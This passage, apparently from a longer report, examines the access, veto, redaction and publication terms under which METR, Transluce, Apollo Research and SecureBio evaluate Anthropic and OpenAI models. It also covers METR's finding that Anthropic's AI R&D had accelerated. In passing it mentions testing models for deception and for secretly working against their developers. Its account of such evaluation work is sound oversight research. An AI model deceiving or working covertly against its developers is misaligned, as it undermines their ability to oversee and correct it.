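| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Not a separate question, since it can refuse approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Information covered by redactions that the evaluator can dispute in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined information, and METR can dispute this in public |
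| OpenAI and Transluce | Only results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | No general veto announced | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |

The six METR staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR used architecture information for its statement about each company's most capable model, so it might not be able to repeat that statement about Anthropic under these terms.

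Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. The public will therefore learn only about released models, although a problem would appear first in models used internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

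Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are secretly working against their developers, has similar rights. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a thread that gives the terms on redaction and conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

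OpenAI also influences what assessors hear. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That would probably reveal who had come forward, which might deter employees with serious concerns. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the evaluators' own staff, and that METR's planned work at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed.

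The two companies also differ on delaying publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out periods for publication and responsible disclosure, and the company can ask assessors to publish later. Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms mentions no such right. In the four-company exercise, the companies had the draft for one week and could not extend that period. A short delay can protect the public, for example by giving a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but a long delay leaves the findings out of date.

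A veto distorts the record even if a company never uses it openly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block or redact it. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but if a company blocked a review entirely, the public record would not show it, and a reader who counted the published reviews would conclude that companies never used their vetoes.

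### Redaction when there is only one company

METR's next large assessment covered only Anthropic, so METR could no longer leave out the company's name. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's agreement with Anthropic predated the embedded program and let the company redact any non-public information.

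Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them. Researchers can use a table like this to see what kinds of evidence are missing, which the general statement in the four-company report doesn't show.

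Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

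Redaction rights did not prevent METR from disagreeing with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published the same day as the report on four companies, under the same kind of redaction right. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

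Anthropic had earlier reported a speedup of 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 times using Anthropic's own index of test scores. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A rival can conclude from these published figures that the unreleased models had pulled further ahead of the old trend, without seeing their scores.

METR referred to those models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These codenames differ from Anthropic's internal ones, so an employee's careless mention of an internal codename wouldn't identify a model in METR's report. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which Anthropic finished training them: July, August to September, and September to October. If Anthropic releases a model and says when its training ended, readers may be able to match it to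 one of the three and learn whatever METR published under that codename.

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. By early December its home page featured the Anthropic assessment but no second report on several companies. A second report would make it harder for a company to withdraw unnoticed, because readers could see if one of the original four was missing, and METR could not protect that company from questions about why.
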